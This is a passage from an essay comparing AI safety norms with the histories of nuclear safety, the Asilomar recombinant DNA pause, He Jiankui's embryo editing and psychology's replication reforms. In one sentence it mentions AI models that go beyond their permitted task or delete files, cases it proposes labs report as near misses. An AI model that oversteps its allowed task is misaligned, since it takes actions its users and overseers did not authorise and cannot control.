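Frontier labs share a reputation, since a disaster at one could bring stricter laws for all of them. But no law like the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for each other's accidents, and they compete for the same customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did. A lab may even gain business when a rival's model goes wrong.

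AI labs get a lot of feedback about ordinary faults, such as an assistant that deletes files, and very little about rare catastrophes. They could copy Cooper by pooling reports of near misses, including cases where a model went beyond its permitted task and someone stopped it in time. Staff would have to feel safe reporting them, which may be harder since OpenAI's October dismissals.

Outside evaluators examine some frontier models, but mostly on terms that the labs set. The cost of chips keeps most companies from building frontier models, but it doesn't stop a careless company with enough money. The new rules in California, New York and the European Union are beginning to subject frontier labs to outside enforcement. On the whole, frontier labs today resemble the chemical manufacturers of the 1990s more than the nuclear operators. But unlike the chemical manufacturers, they are few enough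 for their chief executives to meet in one room and compare inspection results.

Diffuse developers meet almost none of the conditions. A hobbyist faces no penalty when someone else's model causes harm, and may never find out how people use hers. Nobody inspects her work before she posts it, and no association can stop her from building models. The distributors' experience suggests that large customers or cloud providers could reach the start-ups among these developers by refusing to deal with any that hadn't passed an inspection. This would not reach a hobbyist who works on her own computer and sells nothing.

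Anaesthetists and nuclear operators honoured people who did dangerous work carefully, but they did not learn to admire withholding that work altogether. Anaesthetists went on putting patients to sleep, and INPO's members wanted their reactors to run for more of the year. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is testing thoroughly before release, rather than deciding never to release.

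## How research norms changed in molecular biology and psychology

Molecular biologists and psychologists compete for discoveries much as machine-learning researchers do, so they are a closer comparison than anaesthetists or reactor operators. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field, and they did so for about seven months. Psychologists began to change what they admired in research after 2011, when many of them began to doubt the findings in their own journals.

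### Early caution about recombinant DNA

By 1973, researchers could join DNA from different sources and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses.

The first attempts at restraint were private. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put into *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Mertz recalls not wanting to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

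That summer, Andrew Lewis, a young and unknown virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients accepted certain precautions. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, walked up to Lewis at a meeting and listed ways to force him to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent samples the next month. He had gained no standing by being careful. NIH later adopted his idea of a signed agreement on precautions, but nobody enforced the agreements and a number of researchers broke them.

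### The pause and the rules that followed

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories were clearly skilled scientists. They included Watson, as well as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the simplest method of making recombinant DNA. They admitted worrying about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

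Biologists could tell from the letter whether it covered their own experiments. They also knew roughly how long they would have to wait, because the signatories called for an international meeting early the next year. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop an experiment already under way, so they knew what he had given up. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists observed the pause universally, though many protested. A biologist who secretly broke it might have left no record, but would also have received no credit for the work.

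About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident, and the organisers then worked through the night on a statement. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, raised their hands against it the next day.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most of the work resume under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The mildest level required little more than lab coats, disinfectant and no eating at the bench. The strictest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Scientists would still defer a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

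The scientists at Asilomar also agreed to develop bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. This gave ambitious researchers a technical problem to solve, much as Hendrycks hoped safety benchmarks would. One group stayed up late and had a design for a safer virus by morning. NIH later required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

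An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference closed. The following year, NIH (1976) issued stricter permanent guidelines, which went to about 25,000 grant holders and contractors. NIH also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their precautions. Readers would then be able to see which authors had followed the rules.

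NIH's original recombinant DNA guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But NIH funded most of the field and could withdraw its money. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm.

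### Whether the people who paused lost credit

A pause in research need not change who gets a result first if everyone observes it. As an invented example, suppose four equally good teams would each take 24 months on average to get a result, and a team that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing each month. If all four stop for seven months, each still has a 25 percent chance of coming first, but if only one stops, its chance falls to about 10 percent.

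Leaders of the pause still won Nobel Prizes. David Baltimore, who had set aside some of his own polio research, won in 1975, and Berg won in 1980, partly for his work on recombinant DNA. These prizes recognised discoveries, so they show only that the pause didn't ruin the winners' reputations. In 1982 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave its award for scientific freedom and responsibility to Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, which is better evidence that restraint earned some regard.

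Mertz, who had postponed her experiment before there was a general pause, fared worse. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer in 1973 on the kind of cloning experiment she had been unable to do. Cohen and Boyer also patented the method, although Mertz had contributed to the techniques behind it. She left for England after her doctorate, partly because of her own ethical concerns, so the postponed experiment doesn't explain everything that happened to her. But she had much less standing to rely on than Berg did.

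Berg lost time and peace of mind over the debate. The public learned of it from newspapers after Asilomar, and he spent much of the next two years at hearings and council meetings. By 1977 he hardly had time for research. That March a television interviewer asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, and he declined to answer. Watson said openly that he regretted it, and called himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter, according to Distillations. Scientists who watched this might have become less willing to raise concerns of their own.

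### Who was missing from Asilomar

Berg chose the final guest list himself, and most guests were people whose work was in question. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that few guests were women and nearly all were white. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that weighing the risks against the benefits was a decision for society.

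The organisers also left out the hardest questions. The historian Charles Weiner wrote, in a passage quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, that the meeting concerned "the means, not the ends" and excluded the genetic alteration of people. The historian Susan Wright argues in *spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted to support NIH's plan for voluntary controls. Biosafety Now, an advocacy group she belongs to, published the piece.

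The narrow agenda may have made agreement possible. Leaders of the 1975 meeting returned to Asilomar twenty-five years later with historians, officials and ethicists. One of the few non-scientists who attended in 1975 reports in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that these leaders thought the conference had succeeded only because it limited itself to safety. Biologists who disagreed about whether anyone should alter human genes could still agree on safety rules, such as not pipetting bacteria by mouth.

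The scientists also had an interest in the result. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers had feared public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on their field. The precautions weren't worthless because of this, and the scientists accepted rules that took time and money to follow. But their fear makes Asilomar weak evidence that researchers will restrain themselves without the threat of outside restrictions.

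Competition also continued. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron remembers scientists queuing for a payphone during breaks to tell colleagues at home about the results they had just heard. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. During the race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules. Yi takes this as a sign that the rules did little to regulate commercial research. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry there to operate, rather than holding back research.

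### He Jiankui

Forty years after Asilomar, some of the scientists behind it joined calls to hold off on editing the genes of human embryos meant for pregnancy, because the children would pass on the changes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The father had HIV, but doctors already had safer ways to keep him from passing on the virus.

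Other scientists condemned him almost at once. More than 100 Chinese researchers signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and the organisers of a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong described it as irresponsible. *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article in which he and his colleagues had proposed ethical principles for such work. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

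He Jiankui apparently expected admiration. Chinese investigators concluded that he had acted for fame and profit and had deliberately avoided supervision. A researcher who expects to become famous soon may discount his colleagues' disapproval, or assume they will change their minds once the experiment works.

Some of those colleagues knew before the public did. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that in April 2018 He had told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy. Mello objected in an email but remained an adviser to one of He's companies for another eight months. His disapproval did not harm He's reputation because nobody else could see it.

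The condemnation came too late to prevent the gene editing of the twins and a third child, born in 2019. It also didn't stop Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, from announcing within months that he wanted to try something similar, though no birth is known to have followed. He Jiankui returned to research after his release from prison in 2022. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that Preventive, a new American company, had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Other scientists may well have been deterred, but fear of prison and existing bans could explain that as easily as fear of disgrace.

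### How psychologists came to admire checking

Psychology's reformers wanted to change ordinary research habits rather than prevent one dangerous act. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported an experiment in which listening to a Beatles song seemed to make students about a year and a half younger. They got this absurd result by measuring many things and reporting only what worked. Their simulations showed that combining four common practices of this kind could raise the chance of a false finding from 5 to 61 percent.

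The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, then repeated 100 published studies for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36 percent of the replications. Critics replied that some replications differed too much from the originals, but many psychologists still concluded that their field had a serious problem.

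The remedies made good practice visible. A psychologist who preregisters a study publishes her hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results, so readers can tell whether she changed the plan to get a better answer. Sharing her data lets them look for mistakes. Both practices became marks of rigour because they address doubts about a researcher's competence. Readers who know how easy it is to find a pattern in noise have reason to think better of a researcher who makes it harder for herself to do so.

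### Why two studies of badges disagree

In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on articles whose authors had shared their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) compared articles from before and after the change. The share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from under 3 percent to 39 percent in the first half of 2015, while the share at four comparison journals stayed low. Articles with badges were also more likely to have data that readers could find and use.

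But the journal had made other changes at about the same time, including to what authors had to disclose about their methods. Researchers who already intended to share their data may also have started sending their papers there. The science writer Hilda Bastian raised similar criticisms in 2017. Comparing the journal with others can't rule out either explanation, because the other journals had neither the badges nor the new policies.

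*Did Awarding Badges Increase Data Sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial involving 160 articles at a medical journal. The researchers emailed half of the authors an offer of a badge for sharing their data and sent the rest an email without the offer. Authors in each group shared only two datasets.

The trial was a better test of the badge alone, but it didn't measure the size of the effect precisely. It estimated that the odds of sharing with a badge were between 0.1 and 9 times the odds without one. If about 3 percent of authors would share anyway, nine times the odds would mean that about 22 percent would share with a badge. The trial is therefore consistent with no effect and with an effect nearly as large as the average increase at *Psychological Science*.

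The circumstances also differed. Medical researchers hold patients' records and may not have asked for permission to publish them, and a late email can't fix that. Psychologists were in a public argument about whether their work was reliable, and they knew the journal's policy before they submitted. A badge probably has more effect where colleagues already care about what it certifies, so it would speed up a change of opinion more than start one.

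Even when an article deserves its data badge, readers may not be able to reproduce its results. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce selected results from 25 articles with data badges. They succeeded for nine without help and for another six after contacting the authors. The remaining errors did not appear to undermine the articles' main conclusions. *Psychological Science* has since made data sharing a normal requirement, so its authors no longer stand out by sharing their data.

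### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A registered report changes the reward more directly. Referees judge the question and method before the researcher collects her data, and the journal promises to publish the result if she follows the plan. She can then get credit for a careful study even if it finds no effect.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

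The higher figure, 96 percent, is suspicious. Suppose half of all tested hypotheses are true, and that studies detect 80 percent of the true ones and wrongly support 5 percent of the false ones. About 43 percent of results should then be positive (½ × 80 + ½ × 5). To reach 96 percent honestly, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and almost never miss a real effect.

The comparison was not an experiment, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Also, 41 of the 71 registered reports were replications, often of disputed findings. But only half of the 30 that tested original ideas had positive results, so replications don't explain most of the gap. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to rate registered reports and similar ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher on rigour and about the same on creativity, though the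 raters could often tell which kind they were reading.

Preregistration without that early review is easier to do badly. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge and found that only two had kept to their plans. Of the others, just one disclosed every change. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by prominent reformers that credited practices such as preregistration with making findings highly replicable, partly because they had said they preregistered the analysis behind that claim when they had not. The retraction suggests that fame no longer protects psychologists who break the new rules.

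### What citations and promotion still reward

Psychologists' research practices have changed more than their citation habits. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined citations to papers tested in three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had received more citations than papers that replicated, and the gap didn't close after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of the later citations to failed findings mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that referees accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

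Those data show a citation gap, but its size is less certain. The gap was widest among papers from *Nature* and *Science*, where the replication project covered only 21 experiments, so a few famous papers could strongly affect the average. The comparison also does not show that being wrong attracts citations, since surprising claims may be both more interesting and less likely to be true.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) estimated that a paper's citations fell by only 5 to 9 percent after a failed replication, a drop that could have been due to chance. Researchers may have thought less of these findings but kept citing them out of habit, or they may not have heard about the failed replications.

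Employers have been slow to change too, at least in medicine. Rice and colleagues (2020) studied the promotion criteria of 92 biomedical faculties around the world. Nearly all of them mentioned peer-reviewed publications, but only one mentioned data sharing. Hiring committees may still value openness without writing it down, but a young researcher who reads the criteria could reasonably decide to spend spare time on another paper instead of on sharing data.

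### How far machine learning resembles these fields

Machine-learning conferences could adopt registered reports fairly easily. Organisers of a NeurIPS workshop tried the format in 2020, accepting proposals before researchers had run their experiments. The format would suit safety evaluations particularly well. A researcher who designed a good test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack would get her paper published whether the result was alarming or dull, so she would have no reason to exaggerate it.

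The rapid spread of code sharing at these conferences also resembles the spread of data sharing at *Psychological Science*. In both fields, researchers adopted a practice that colleagues could see and that still left them with something to publish. Asilomar is a better guide to restraint, which leaves researchers with less to publish. Biologists accepted a temporary pause that respected colleagues had proposed and that covered a short list of experiments. A few leading AI researchers could propose something equally specific, such as withholding the weights of any model that passes a particular test of hacking ability until defenders have had access to it for three months.

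Such a proposal would face much stronger commercial pressure in machine learning than in molecular biology in 1974, when hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA and most researchers depended on one public agency, the NIH. Once companies entered the field, the rules became harder to keep. Frontier labs already have customers, investors and their own money, so no funder can influence them as the NIH influenced biologists. A public agency or a cloud company that gives academics computing time could attach conditions to it, but these would affect only the people who need it.

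Far more people can also act alone in machine learning. Berg's generation knew one another from the same few conferences, and a newcomer often had to ask a colleague for materials. Berg took many of these requests by phone and could ask callers whether they had considered the danger. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to speak to anyone. He Jiankui's experiment led to three births, and repeating it would have required a clinic, embryologists and willing parents. But if a developer ignores her peers and releases a dangerous model, thousands of strangers can download it in an afternoon.
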